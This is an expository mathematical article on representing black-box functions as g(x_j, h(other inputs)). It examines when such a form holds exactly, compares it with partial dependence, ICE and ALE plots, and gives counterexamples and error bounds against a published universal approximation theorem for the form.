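# Writing a black-box function as g(x_j, h(the other inputs)): what approximation theorems guarantee and what they tell an interpreter

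## What does it mean to write a function as g(x_j, h(rest))?

A black-box function returns a number for any input values the user picks, but its formula or program is unavailable or too long to follow. Computer simulations in engineering are a common example. So are surrogate models, fast approximations that engineers train on a simulation's inputs and outputs to avoid running it each time. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that surrogates reduce computation but make it even harder to see how the inputs affect the output.

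The function f(x1, ..., xd) has d inputs. Each input ranges over a closed interval, so the domain of f is a box, usually rescaled to [0,1]^d. Anyone trying to understand f wants to know how the output changes when one input changes, and whether that change depends on the values of the other inputs. A curve can show all of f when there is one input, and a surface can when there are two, but no single surface can when there are three or more.

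One way back to a surface is to keep one input visible and compress all the others into a single number:

f(x) = g(x_j, h(rest))

In the two-argument form, g(x_j, h(rest)), x_j is the isolated input, "rest" stands for the other d − 1 inputs, and h is the latent function, which turns those inputs into one number. However large d is, g has only two arguments, so one can plot it. In *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, Zhang and Apley (2023) proposed this form for visualizing black-box functions, along with a neural network (the IANN) that searches for g and h.

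### A wave with four inputs

Zhang and Apley's running example is the harmonic wave from physics, the displacement of a point on a wave:

f(x) = x1 sin(2πx3/x2 + x4)

Here x1 is the amplitude and x2 the wavelength, both between 0.5 and 2. The position x3 of the point runs from 0 to 1, and the phase x4 from 0 to π. If we isolate the amplitude, we can read an exact decomposition directly from the formula, with h = 2πx3/x2 + x4 and g(x1, h) = x1 sin h. Over these ranges, h runs from 0 (position and phase both zero) to 5π (position 1, wavelength 0.5, phase π).

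A wavelength of 1, a position of 0.25 and a phase of 0 give h = π/2. So do a wavelength of 2, a position of 0.5 and a phase of 0, and so does a position of 0 with a phase of π/2 at any wavelength. These situations are physically different, but f equals x1 in all of them. Writing f in this form means that once h is known, the separate values of x2, x3 and x4 add no information about f.

We can plot f as a surface over two axes, x1 and h. A cut at fixed h is a straight line in x1 with slope sin h. At h = π/2 the line rises from 0.5 to 2; at h = π it is flat at zero, so the amplitude has no effect; at h = 3π/2 it falls from −0.5 to −2. A cut at fixed x1 is a sine curve with two and a half periods. The surface looks like a corrugated sheet whose ridges get higher and troughs deeper towards x1 = 2. A reader who had never seen the formula could learn from the plot that the amplitude acts linearly,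 and that the other inputs determine whether a larger amplitude raises or lowers the displacement.

The sheet does not show how wavelength, position and phase combine to make h. To see that, we can treat h as a new function of three inputs and split it in the same way. Isolating the phase gives h = x4 + h2, where h2 = 2πx3/x2. Since h2 has only two inputs, we can plot it as a surface. Three surfaces therefore cover four inputs, and in general d − 1 surfaces cover d inputs. We read them as a chain. At a short wavelength, h2 climbs faster with position, so h does too, and f runs through more cycles.

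The pair (g, h) is not unique. Moving the sine into the latent function, so that h = sin(2πx3/x2 + x4) and g(x1, h) = x1·h, gives the same f but changes the shape of the surface g. The values along the h axis therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how h depends on its inputs.

### Nesting instead of adding

The two-argument form is a composition: the output of h becomes an argument of g. The mathematical literature speaks of superposition when functions sit inside one another like this, with sums allowed where stated. Statisticians more often simplify a function of many inputs by adding. An additive model has the form

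f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

and d separate curves describe it completely.

Additive models are a special case of the two-argument form. Let h be the sum of all the terms except f_j, and let g(x_j, h) = f_j(x_j) + h. The same g works for the more general form a(x_j) + b(rest), where b can be any function, with a in place of f_j and h = b. Neither form allows x_j to interact with the other inputs. Under the standard definition, given in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), two inputs interact if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. So x_j interacts with none of the other inputs exactly when f splits into a(x_j) + b(rest). On the surface, all cuts along x_j would then be copies of one curve, shifted up or down. The cuts through the harmonic wave are lines of different slopes, so no additive model can reproduce it.

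A sum of one-input functions can represent more functions if we add terms to it. The functional ANOVA decomposition, which Palar and colleagues describe, starts with a constant and the one-input functions, then adds a function for every pair of inputs, every triple, and so on up to one function of all d inputs. For the harmonic wave, the last term is not zero, and it can't be plotted because it depends on all four inputs at once. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2018) builds a different kind of sum into a neural network, applying each curve to a weighted sum of the inputs rather than to a single input. With enough curves, additive index models can approximate very general functions, but the outermost operation is still a sum.

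Nesting handles the wave in one step because it lets x1 interact with all the other inputs through h. However, the entire curve that f traces as x_j varies can depend on the other inputs only through one number, the value of h. This restricts f only when there are three or more inputs, since with two, h can be the second input. The harmonic wave was chosen to satisfy this restriction.

### What the usual plots leave out

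Analysts already have several plots for the effect of a single input, and the harmonic wave shows where they fall short.

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which sets x_j to a value, averages f over the distribution of all the other inputs, and repeats this along the range of x_j to produce one curve. For the amplitude of the wave, x1, that curve is x1 times the average of sin h. If all inputs are independent and uniform on their ranges, averaging sin h over the phase gives (2/π) cos(2πx3/x2), and averaging that over position and wavelength gives about −0.05. The plot is therefore a nearly flat line, falling from about −0.03 to −0.10, while the function ranges from −2 to 2. A reader who took the plot at face value would conclude that amplitude hardly matters.

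The same problem can occur without sine waves. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations in which the output has a slope of +5 in x2 when x3 is at least zero and −5 otherwise, with each case equally likely. They fitted a boosted tree model, and its partial dependence plot for x2 was flat because the rising and falling halves cancelled. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, call it aggregation bias when an average masks interactions in this way.

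To remedy this, Goldstein and colleagues proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. It draws one curve for each observation by holding the other inputs at that observation's values while x_j varies over its range. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For the wave, the ICE plot is a fan of straight lines with slopes between −1 and 1, which shows that the function is linear in x_j and that x_j interacts with the other inputs. But the plot doesn't show which settings of wavelength, position and phase produce a rising line. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, adds that the curves increasingly overlap as the number of observations grows.

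Accumulated local effects plots answer a different worry. When inputs are correlated, partial dependence evaluates f at combinations that never occur in the data, where a flexible model may behave erratically. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, instead takes the local slope of f in x_j, averages it only over values of the other inputs that occur together with that value of x_j, and adds up these averaged slopes along the axis. This avoids the extrapolation. It still yields a single averaged curve, so for independent inputs the wave's amplitude gets a line of slope −0.05 again. (Apley also defines a version for pairs of inputs, which recovers interactions two at a time.)

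Compared with these, the surface of the two-argument form keeps the individual ICE curves and orders them along the h axis. Zhang and Apley describe it as smoothly piecing the ICE curves together. The second surface in the chain shows what determines each curve's position on that axis. This works only if the curves fit along one axis.

### Two ways of measuring closeness

Most functions of practical interest will not have this form exactly, so the question is how closely a function of this form can approximate them. This question is usually studied for continuous functions. A function is continuous if, at every point and for any tolerance on the output, all sufficiently small changes in the inputs keep the output within that tolerance. The harmonic wave is continuous on its box, but a function that jumps from 0 to 1 as an input crosses a threshold is not.

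Let F be an approximation to f. The uniform error is the largest gap |f(x) − F(x)| on the box (strictly, the supremum). The mean error is the average of |f(x) − F(x)|^p over the box, for some fixed p ≥ 1. Many papers take the p-th root of this average and call the result the L^p norm of the error. Uniform approximation brings the uniform error below a chosen bound, and mean approximation does the same for the mean error.

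The uniform error can be much larger than the mean error. Suppose F is off by 1 on a thousandth of the box and exact everywhere else. The uniform error is then 1, while the mean error is 0.001 for every p. If f has a variance of 1, F explains 99.9% of it, which most people would call an excellent fit. Yet the region where F is wrong can span much of each input's range. With ten inputs, a cube that covers half the range of every input fills only 1/1024 of the volume.

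On [0,1]^d, a uniform error below 0.01 forces the average error below 0.01 as well, so uniform approximation is the stronger guarantee. A class of functions has the universal approximation property if it contains, for every continuous function and every tolerance, a member within that tolerance. Whether a class has this property can depend on which error is meant. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found the smallest layer width at which networks of ReLU units (units that compute max(0, t)) have the property for mean error, and proved that the same width does not always suffice for uniform error. According to the known bounds collected in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025), ReLU networks with one output and d ≥ 2 inputs on [0,1]^d need width d + 1 for uniform error,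 while width d is enough for mean error.

### Exact, approximate and fitted

Exact representation and approximability are different claims about the two-argument form. An exact representation means that f(x) = g(x_j, h(rest)) at every point of the box, as in the wave example. Approximability means that for each tolerance, some pair g and h approximates f to within that tolerance, and the pair may change completely as the tolerance shrinks. Zhang and Apley state a theorem that every continuous f can be uniformly approximated in this form with continuous g and h, whichever input one isolates, but the theorem is false when f has three or more inputs.

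A fitted estimate is one particular pair that a training procedure has found from finitely many evaluations of f. Zhang and Apley score such pairs by test r², the share of the variance of f that the fit explains at fresh sample points. Their network reached 99.8% on the wave with the amplitude isolated. An exact pair exists in that case, so the missing 0.2% comes from the fitting and not from the form. A low score is harder to interpret, because either no good pair exists or the procedure failed to find one. Even a high score doesn't show that the fit has recovered the mechanism behind f. Vaughan and colleagues call this model recoverability, distinguish it from explainability in their own networks, and concede that in practice a user will never know how much of it a given fit has. If f is itself a surrogate for a simulation, test r² against f also doesn't measure the error between f and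 the simulation.

Test r² is also based on a mean error, with p = 2, and is computed from a finite sample. The earlier approximation is wrong by 1 on a thousandth of the box. A test set of 1,000 random points misses that region about 37% of the time, and test r² is then 100%.

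## When does a function have this form exactly?

If a function has the form g(x_j, h(the other inputs)), the other inputs affect its output only through h. Any two settings of them with the same value of h must therefore give the same output at every value of x_j.

Conversely, f has this form if there is a function h of the other inputs such that settings with equal h always give equal curves. We can then define g(t, u) as the value of f at x_j = t and any setting with h = u, since all such settings give the same value. If f and h are continuous, g is continuous too, because the box is closed and bounded.

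Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* proves a version of this condition for consumers' preferences without using derivatives. The proof constructs h by fixing x_j at a reference value c and setting h(rest) = f(c, rest). This always works there because Bergstrom requires g to increase with h, but it can fail without that requirement. For example, if f = (x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5)² on [0,1]^3 and we isolate x3, fixing it at 0.5 gives h = (x1 + x2 − 1)². This h equals 1 both when x1 = x2 = 0 and when x1 = x2 = 1, but at x3 = 0, f is 2.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. So f can't be written as a function of x3 and this h, although it can be written as a function of x3 and h = x1 + x2.

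Every function f has this form if h may be discontinuous. For example, h can interleave the decimal digits of the other inputs, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324. With a fixed convention for numbers that have two decimal expansions, no two settings of those inputs share a value of h, so g can recover them and compute f. *A Simple Algorithm for Approximation by Nomographic Functions* (2015) cites results of this kind for a more restrictive form, and warns that designs based on them are very susceptible to noise.

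A continuous h of two or more inputs always gives some different settings the same value. On any circle in the plane of two inputs, h has a lowest and a highest point, and it takes every value in between on both arcs connecting them. So if f has three or more inputs and has this form with a continuous h, some different settings of the other inputs must share a value of h, and f must have the same curve in x_j at those settings.

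### One function, three choices of input

Let f = x1x2 + x3 on [0,1]^3. Isolating x3 works at once, with h = x1x2 and g(x3, h) = x3 + h.

Isolating x1 fails. At x1 = 0 the function equals x3, and at x1 = 1 it equals x2 + x3. Two settings of (x2, x3) that give the same curve in x1 must therefore agree in x3 and in x2 + x3, which makes them the same setting. So h would have to take a different value at every point of a square, and no continuous real-valued function does that. The inputs x1 and x2 play the same role in f, so isolating x2 fails too, and x3 is the only input for which f has an exact two-argument form.

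### A test with derivatives

It is hard to compare whole curves for every pair of settings. For smooth functions there is a test that works at one setting at a time. If g and h are differentiable, the chain rule gives, for every input x_i other than x_j,

∂f/∂x_i = (∂g/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i)

The gradient of f with respect to the other inputs is the number ∂g/∂h times the gradient of h. Only ∂g/∂h can change with x_j, because h doesn't contain x_j. So as x_j varies while the other inputs stay fixed, the gradient of f in those inputs may grow, shrink or reverse, but it must stay on one line. Zhang and Apley choose which input to isolate by measuring how close the gradient comes to staying on one line.

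Equivalently, for any two inputs x_i and x_k other than x_j, the ratio (∂f/∂x_i)/(∂f/∂x_k) must not depend on x_j. Setting its derivative in x_j to zero and multiplying out gives a differential equation in f alone:

(∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)(∂f/∂x_k) = (∂²f/∂x_k∂x_j)(∂f/∂x_i)

Filom, Kording and Farhoodi (2020), in *PDE Constraints on Smooth Hierarchical Functions Computed by Neural Networks*, derive this equation for three inputs and credit R. C. Buck with an earlier version from the 1970s.

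The function x1x2 + x3 passes the test with x3 isolated, because its gradient in (x1, x2) is (x2, x1), which doesn't involve x3. It fails with x1 isolated, because its gradient in (x2, x3) is (x1, 1), whose direction changes by 45 degrees as x1 goes from 0 to 1. The function x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x1 fails for every input. Its gradient in (x1, x2) is (x2 + x3, x1 + x3), whose direction changes with x3 wherever x1 and x2 differ, and the other two cases follow by symmetry.

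The harmonic wave, x1 sin(2πx3/x2 + x4), passes when we isolate the amplitude x1, because x1 then only multiplies the gradient in the other three inputs. The other choices fail:

- With the wavelength x2 isolated, the ratio of the slopes in position and phase is 2π/x2.
- With the position x3 isolated, the ratio of the slopes in wavelength and phase is −2πx3/x2².
- With the phase x4 isolated, the ratio of the slopes in amplitude and position is x2 tan(2πx3/x2 + x4)/(2πx1).

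Each ratio varies with the isolated input. Zhang and Apley found relatively low test r² for these three choices, and suggest that in such cases h may be too complex for a network of limited size to estimate. A more basic problem is that no continuous h gives an exact representation.

The chain rule argument assumed that g and h were differentiable, but for a continuously differentiable f, a turning gradient rules out the two-argument form even when g and h are merely continuous. Suppose that at some setting of the other inputs, the gradients for x_j = s and x_j = t lie on different lines. By the inverse function theorem, the two numbers f(s, rest) and f(t, rest) then determine the position on a small two-dimensional patch of settings. If f had the two-argument form, points of the patch with the same value of h would also have the same two numbers, so h would have to be one-to-one on the patch,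 which is impossible for a continuous function from two dimensions to one.

### Where the test is only local

Passing the test is a weaker result than failing it. Filom and colleagues prove that if the equation holds for all pairs i and k near a point, and at least one slope ∂f/∂x_i with i ≠ j is non-zero there, then f has the two-argument form near that point. One can take h to be f with x_j fixed at its value at the point, as *On Functions Computed on Trees* (Farhoodi, Filom and colleagues, 2019) does for three inputs. The gradient of f in the other inputs is then a multiple of the gradient of h. So at fixed x_j, moving along a level set of h leaves f unchanged, and near the point f depends only on x_j and h.

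Where all the slopes in the other inputs vanish, the equation reads 0 = 0 and there is no direction to compare. A large flat region of this kind can separate parts of the box that each have the form but don't fit together. For example, draw three separate discs in the (x1, x2) square. Let a, b and c be smooth bumps, each positive inside its own disc and zero outside it, and let

f = a(x1, x2) + b(x1, x2)·x3 + c(x1, x2)·x3²

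With x3 isolated, the gradient in (x1, x2) stays on its line because at most one of the bumps is active at any point. The function f has the two-argument form near every point, but not on the whole box.

Suppose a continuous h existed. Outside the discs, f is zero for every x3, and since that region is connected, the values of h there fill an interval. Inside each disc the curves are not zero, so the values of h must lie entirely above or entirely below that interval. Since there are three discs, at least two have values on the same side. In both of these, h approaches the same endpoint of the interval at the edge of the disc, so the two discs share some values of h. But one disc gives, say, constant curves and the other gives rising lines, which contradicts the set condition.

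If every slope in the other inputs is positive throughout the box, the level sets of a slice are connected, and the test decides whether the function has this form on the whole box. Farhoodi and colleagues show that the test is also global for polynomials, and that g and h can then be polynomials too. Their general theorem for analytic functions (those with a convergent power series around each point) is only local.

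### Trade-offs between goods

Economists reached the same condition while studying aggregation, by asking when one index, such as "food", can stand in for a long list of goods. According to Frondel and Schmidt's *Separability* (2008), Masazo Sono (1945) and Wassily Leontief (1947) independently introduced the idea for both consumption and production. Leontief published *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* in an economics journal and a companion paper, *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, in a mathematics journal.

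Let U be a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods that a consumer prefers. The marginal rate of substitution between two goods is the rate at which the consumer would give up one for a little more of the other. It equals the ratio of the slopes of U in the two goods. A group of goods is separable from another good if the marginal rates of substitution within the group don't depend on the quantity of that other good, which is the ratio test above with the other good as x_j. Economists call preferences weakly separable when each group in a partition of the goods is separable from every good outside it. If U increases in every good, the two-argument form is weak separability with x_j alone in one group and all the other goods in a second.

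Bergstrom gives an example where this fails. A consumer prefers a car to a bicycle when either comes with ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle when there is no gasoline. These preferences can't be described using an index of "transport" that is computed from cars and bicycles alone and for which higher is always better.

When separability holds, the consumer can decide in two stages, for example by first setting a budget for clothes and then choosing which clothes to buy. Given the budget, the best choice depends only on the prices of clothes, so the consumer can ignore how much of the other goods to buy. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) traces this use of the idea to Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman in the late 1950s.

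Gorman's definition doesn't use derivatives. It requires the consumer to rank bundles within the group in the same order whatever the quantity of the outside good. This is slightly stronger than the two-argument form needs. The function (x3 − 0.5)x1x2 has the form, with h = x1x2, and its ratio of slopes is x2/x1 for every x3 other than 0.5. But raising x3 past 0.5 reverses the ranking of any two bundles (x1, x2) with different products. In economics, the assumption that utility never falls as quantities rise excludes such cases. A black-box function need not satisfy this assumption, so a reversal like the one in Bergstrom's example doesn't by itself rule out the form.

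Weak separability is also a much weaker condition than additivity. Bergstrom states that preferences over at least three goods that matter have an additive utility function exactly when every subset of the goods is separable from the rest. The two-argument form requires only one subset to be separable from the rest.

### Hilbert's equation and nomographic functions

Mathematicians came to nested functions through the thirteenth problem on David Hilbert's list of 1900, which concerns the equation

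f^7 + x1 f^3 + x2 f^2 + x3 f + 1 = 0

The root f of Hilbert's seventh-degree equation is a function of the equation's three coefficients. Hilbert proposed proving that no finite combination of continuous functions of two arguments can represent f. Kolmogorov and Arnold later disproved this claim by using sums of nested functions.

The ratio test shows that a single two-argument form is not enough. Differentiating the equation gives slopes in x1, x2 and x3 in the proportions f² : f : 1. The root is never zero, since the equation would then read 1 = 0, and on a smooth branch it changes with every coefficient. With x3 isolated, the ratio of the slopes in x1 and x2 is f. With x1 isolated, the ratio of the other two slopes is again f, and with x2 isolated it is f². All three choices fail because each ratio varies with the isolated input.

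Raudenbush (1927), in *On Hilbert's Thirteenth Paris Problem*, ruled out a larger class of forms for the root, F(α(x1, x2), β(x2, x3)), where x2 enters twice and F, α and β are analytic. The proof again relies mainly on the chain rule. If the root f had this form, it would satisfy a quadratic equation Af² + f + C = 0, where A depends only on x1 and x2, and C only on x2 and x3. Raudenbush then shows that A can't depend on x1, so f wouldn't either, which is false. The same proof works when x1 or x3 is the repeated input.

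Buck studied a class at the other extreme, which is much narrower than the two-argument form. A function is nomographic if

f(x) = φ(φ1(x1) + ... + φd(xd))

with φ and all the φ_i continuous. Any input of a nomographic function can serve as the isolated one, with h as the sum of the remaining terms. For increasing utility functions of three or more goods there is a converse: if the nested form holds for every order of the goods, Blackorby and colleagues report, the function is nomographic. So x1x2 + x3, which allows only one choice of isolated input, is not.

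Every function of two inputs has the two-argument form, but most are not nomographic. Bergstrom's example is U = x1 + x2 + x1x2², for non-negative quantities. U(1, 1) = U(3, 0) = 3 and U(3, 2) = U(8, 1) = 17. If U were an increasing function of φ1(x1) + φ2(x2), these sums would also be equal within each pair. Adding the two equalities between sums and cancelling common terms would then give U(1, 2) = U(8, 0), but U(1, 2) is 7 and U(8, 0) is 8.

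Buck (1982), in *Nomographic functions are nowhere dense*, proved that any continuous function can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, measured by uniform error, into another continuous function that has no nomographic function near it. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to the two-argument form, which covers a much larger class of functions.

### How many conditions are there?

For a single split, suppose f has a non-zero slope in one of the other inputs. The ratio of its slope in each of the remaining d − 2 inputs to that slope must not vary with x_j. This gives d − 2 differential equations, so a function of two inputs has none to satisfy and a function of three inputs has one.

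The nested form, in which we split h again until only functions of two inputs remain, requires more equations. The slopes of h have the same ratios as the slopes of f, so we can write the conditions on h as equations in f. The second split adds d − 3 equations to the first split's d − 2, the third adds d − 4, and so on, for a total of (d − 1)(d − 2)/2. Farhoodi and colleagues start instead with one equation for each set of three inputs, d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 in all, and show that in general (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 of them are enough.

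| Inputs | Equations for one split | Equations for the full nested form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 36 |
| 20 | 18 | 171 |

The extra equations matter when there are four or more inputs. Consider f = x4 + h, where h = x1x2x3 + x1 + x2 + x3. The first split is exact with x4 isolated, but h, which Filom and colleagues use as a counterexample for three inputs, can't be split again. The ratio of its slopes in x1 and x2 is (x2x3 + 1)/(x1x3 + 1), which varies with x3, so isolating x3 fails. Because h is symmetric in its inputs, isolating x1 or x2 fails too. Isolating one of these three inputs first doesn't work either. With x1 isolated, for example, the ratio of the slopes of f in x2 and x4 is x1x3 + 1, which varies with x1. An analyst could therefore draw f exactly as a surface over x4 and h, but couldn't draw h exactly in the same way.

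Economists call the nested form strongly recursive. It suits consumption over time, where x_j is consumption in period one and h is the value of all later consumption. Bergstrom points out that the trade-off between periods two and three then doesn't depend on consumption in period one. The trade-off between periods one and two may still depend on consumption in period three.

Counting equations only roughly measures how special a function must be, because each equation has to hold at every point. Farhoodi and colleagues therefore call their count heuristic. They also give two cases where one can count the functions themselves or their free coefficients.

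In the first, all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, including the output of h. With three inputs, the two inputs inside h have four settings, and each setting gives one of four possible curves in x_j. Because h takes only two values, at most two different curves can occur, so 88 of the 256 functions have this form. With four inputs and full nesting in a fixed order, 520 of the 65,536 functions do.

The second case is polynomials of bounded degree. A general polynomial of degree at most 4 in ten inputs has 1,001 free coefficients, but the polynomials that a given nesting of two-input polynomials can produce form a set of dimension at most 170.

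These counts concern exact representation, and a function that violates every equation may still lie close to one that satisfies them all. Buck showed in *The Solutions to a Smooth PDE Can Be Dense in C[I]* that some polynomial differential equations have solutions uniformly close to any continuous function on a cube. So knowing that f must satisfy certain equations doesn't tell us how well the two-argument form can approximate other functions.

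## Can one such term approximate every continuous function at every point?

Zhang and Apley answer yes. Theorem 2.1 of their article, published in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics*, states that for every continuous f on [0,1]^d, every input x_j and every ε > 0, there are continuous functions g and h with

|f(x) − g(x_j, h(rest))| < ε at every point x of the box.

The proof is in the article's supplementary materials. The theorem is trivial with two inputs, because g can be f itself, but it is false with three or more. A counterexample requires only the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that changes from positive to negative along a path is zero somewhere on it.

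### Opposite points of a square

Let

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3

on [0,1]^3, and isolate x1. This f is a weighted average of x2 and x3, with x1 as the weight. At x1 = 1 it equals x2, and at x1 = 0 it equals x3, so the single number h would have to carry both.

The choice h = x2 + x3 fails because it equals 1 at both (x2, x3) = (1, 0) and (x2, x3) = (0, 1). When x1 = 1, f is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second, but g(1, 1) is a single number, so it differs from f by at least 1/2 at one of them.

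Every continuous h has such a pair. For each point p = (x2, x3) on the edge of the square, let p′ = (1 − x2, 1 − x3) be the opposite point, and let D(p) = h(p) − h(p′). Then D(p′) = −D(p). Along the edge from p to p′, D changes continuously from D(p) to −D(p), so it is zero at some point, and h takes the same value at that point and its opposite.

At any point on the edge, x2 or x3 is 0 or 1, and at the opposite point that coordinate has the other value. Let x1 be 1 if that coordinate is x2, and 0 if it is x3. Then f is 0 at one of the two points and 1 at the other, but g(x1, h) is the same at both. The uniform error is therefore at least 1/2 for every continuous h and every g, even a discontinuous one.

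Since f always lies between 0 and 1, the constant function 1/2 has the same largest error as the best function of x1 and h.

For d > 3, the same formula works, with f ignoring the extra inputs. Fixing those inputs at 0 turns any candidate h into a continuous function of x2 and x3, so the argument applies unchanged.

Zhang and Apley's caveat that h may be too complex to estimate doesn't fix the theorem, because the bound of 1/2 holds for every continuous h, however complex. The h that interleaves decimal digits avoids the bound only because it is discontinuous.

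### Isolating another input

The theorem states that an approximation exists for every choice of isolated input, so a single input that fails refutes it. The same f also refutes the weaker claim that, for every continuous function, an analyst can choose at least one input that works.

Isolate x2. Let u be the value of f at x2 = 0 and v its value at x2 = 1:

u = (1 − x1)x3 and v = u + x1

Suppose we can move x1 and x3 along a closed path so that the point (u, v) goes once around the boundary of a square with side L. By the argument above, h takes the same value at two places on the path where (u, v) is at opposite points of the boundary. Between those two places, u or v differs by L, so the error is at least L/2.

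As x1 and x3 vary, (u, v) fills the triangle 0 ≤ u ≤ v ≤ 1. When x1 < 1, we can recover the inputs from x1 = v − u and x3 = u/(1 − x1), so any closed path in the triangle that avoids the corner (0, 1) comes from a closed path of inputs. The triangle contains the square with u between 0 and 1/2 and v between 1/2 and 1. This square touches (0, 1), but slightly smaller squares inside it don't, so L can be as close to 1/2 as we like, and the error is at least 1/4.

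No better bound is possible, because one pair achieves 1/4. Take h = u + v. Where h has the value s, u ranges over an interval no longer than 1/2. Call its midpoint m(s), and let

g(x2, s) = (1 − x2)·m(s) + x2·(s − m(s))

The error is then |u − m(s)|·|1 − 2x2|, which never exceeds 1/4. Swapping x2 with x3 and replacing x1 with 1 − x1 leaves f unchanged, so isolating x3 also gives 1/4. Whichever input the analyst isolates, the largest error is at least a quarter of the range of f.

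### Pólya and Szegő's function

The question is much older than the network. "Do functions of three variables exist at all?" is how Knepley and Actor (2018), in *Understanding Multivariate Computation using the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem*, quote it from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's problem book, first published in German in 1925. According to Antoulas, Gosea and Poussot-Vassal (2026), in *Variable decoupling and the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem for rational functions*, problem 119 of the book asks whether every function of three variables has the form φ(ψ(x, y), z), and the book proves that

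f(x, y, z) = xy + yz + zx

does not.

The earlier derivative test agrees, but neither result says how close an approximation can come. The closed-path argument does. Since f is symmetric, it is enough to isolate z. Now u = xy is the value at z = 0, and v = xy + x + y is the value at z = 1. The product of x and y is u and their sum is v − u, so x and y are the two roots of

t² − (v − u)t + u = 0

Consider the square with u between 0 and L and v between 1 − L and 1. For its edge to come from a closed path of inputs, the roots must be real and lie between 0 and 1 at every point of it. We can then take x to be the smaller root, and both roots vary continuously. The roots are real when (v − u)² ≥ 4u. This condition is tightest at the corner where u = L and v = 1 − L, where it reads

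(1 − 2L)² ≥ 4L

The largest L below 1 that satisfies this is (2 − √3)/2, about 0.134. For this L, the roots also stay between 0 and 1. The corners of the square come from setting (x, y) to (0, 0.866), (0, 1), (0.202, 0.664) and (0.366, 0.366). The uniform error is therefore at least L/2 = (2 − √3)/4, about 0.067, whichever input one isolates.

This bound is also exact. With h = u + v = 2xy + x + y, the values of xy that share a given h fill an interval, whose greatest length is L, at h = 1. Using midpoints as before gives a pair whose error never exceeds 0.067, just over 2% of f's range from 0 to 3. So the function that Pólya and Szegő used to show that the form can fail comes quite close to having it, unlike x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3.

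Most of the other early results also concern exact representation. Filom and colleagues list several proofs that xy + yz + zx can't be written as g(u(x, y), v(x, z)) with continuous g, u and v, even though x enters twice. Yamada and Akashi (2005), in *A relation between multidimensional data compression and Hilbert’s 13th problem*, state this without requiring continuity. That version is false, because u could encode both x and y in one number. They also note that the function equals x(y + z) + yz, a sum of two terms that each have the two-argument form.

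The counterexample x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 has appeared before. In 2019 KhashF asked on MathOverflow, in *Continuous functions of three variables as superpositions of two variable functions*, whether a single term g(f(x, y), z) can always represent a continuous function, at least locally. The mathematician Piotr Hajłasz replied with x(1 − z) + yz, which is the same function with the variables renamed. His proof also compares z = 0 with z = 1, but it treats g(t, 0) as an invertible function of t without showing that it is. A commenter, Aleksei Kulikov, objected to this step and asked where the proof used continuity, since the claim is false without it. The opposite-points argument fills this gap and also bounds the error.

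Bieberbach (1931) claimed in *Remarks on Hilbert’s Thirteenth Problem* that for every n, some continuous function of three variables can't be uniformly approximated by nesting at most n polynomials of two variables. The claim is true for n = 2, as the bound of 1/4 shows. It is false for large n, because Kolmogorov and Arnold later showed that every continuous function can be represented exactly by sums of a fixed number of terms. Morris (2020) recounts this history in *Hilbert 13*. Bieberbach's argument assumes that if two polynomials are uniformly close, their coefficients are close too. This fails when the degree is unlimited, because a polynomial can stay within 0.01 of zero on an interval and still have an enormous coefficient of x. Bieberbach acknowledged a fatal error in the paper in a 1933 addendum.

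### How common is the failure?

The closed-path argument works for any continuously differentiable function that fails the derivative test. Where the gradients for x_j = s and x_j = t lie on different lines, the pairs (f(s, rest), f(t, rest)) fill a small region of the plane as the other inputs vary over a small patch, again by the inverse function theorem. This region contains a square with some side L > 0, and a closed path on the patch traces the square's edge. The uniform error is therefore at least L/2, so one such term can neither represent the function exactly nor approximate it arbitrarily closely at every point.

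The harmonic wave, x1 sin(2πx3/x2 + x4), is an example when we isolate the phase x4. Write θ = 2πx3/x2. The wave equals x1 sin θ at x4 = 0 and x1 cos θ at x4 = π/2. These two values are the coordinates of a point at distance x1 from the origin and angle θ. Since x1 runs from 0.5 to 2, the points fill a ring. A square of side 1.37 fits in the ring beside the hole, and we can trace its edge by fixing the wavelength x2 at 0.5 and varying the amplitude x1 and the position x3. Any g(x4, h) with a continuous h is therefore wrong by at least 0.68 somewhere, for a function that ranges from −2 to 2. If we isolate the amplitude instead, the error can be zero.

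This bound on the largest error doesn't by itself explain Zhang and Apley's relatively low test r² when the phase is isolated, because test r² depends on the mean error.

A positive lower bound on the approximation error is also typical among continuous functions. Buck's theorem for nomographic functions has a counterpart for the two-argument form when there are three or more inputs. It says that any continuous function can be changed slightly so that no function of this form is close to the result. To show this when x1 is the isolated input, we can approximate any continuous function closely by a polynomial p. If the gradient of p in x2 and x3 has different directions at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 for some setting of the other inputs, p already has a positive lower bound.

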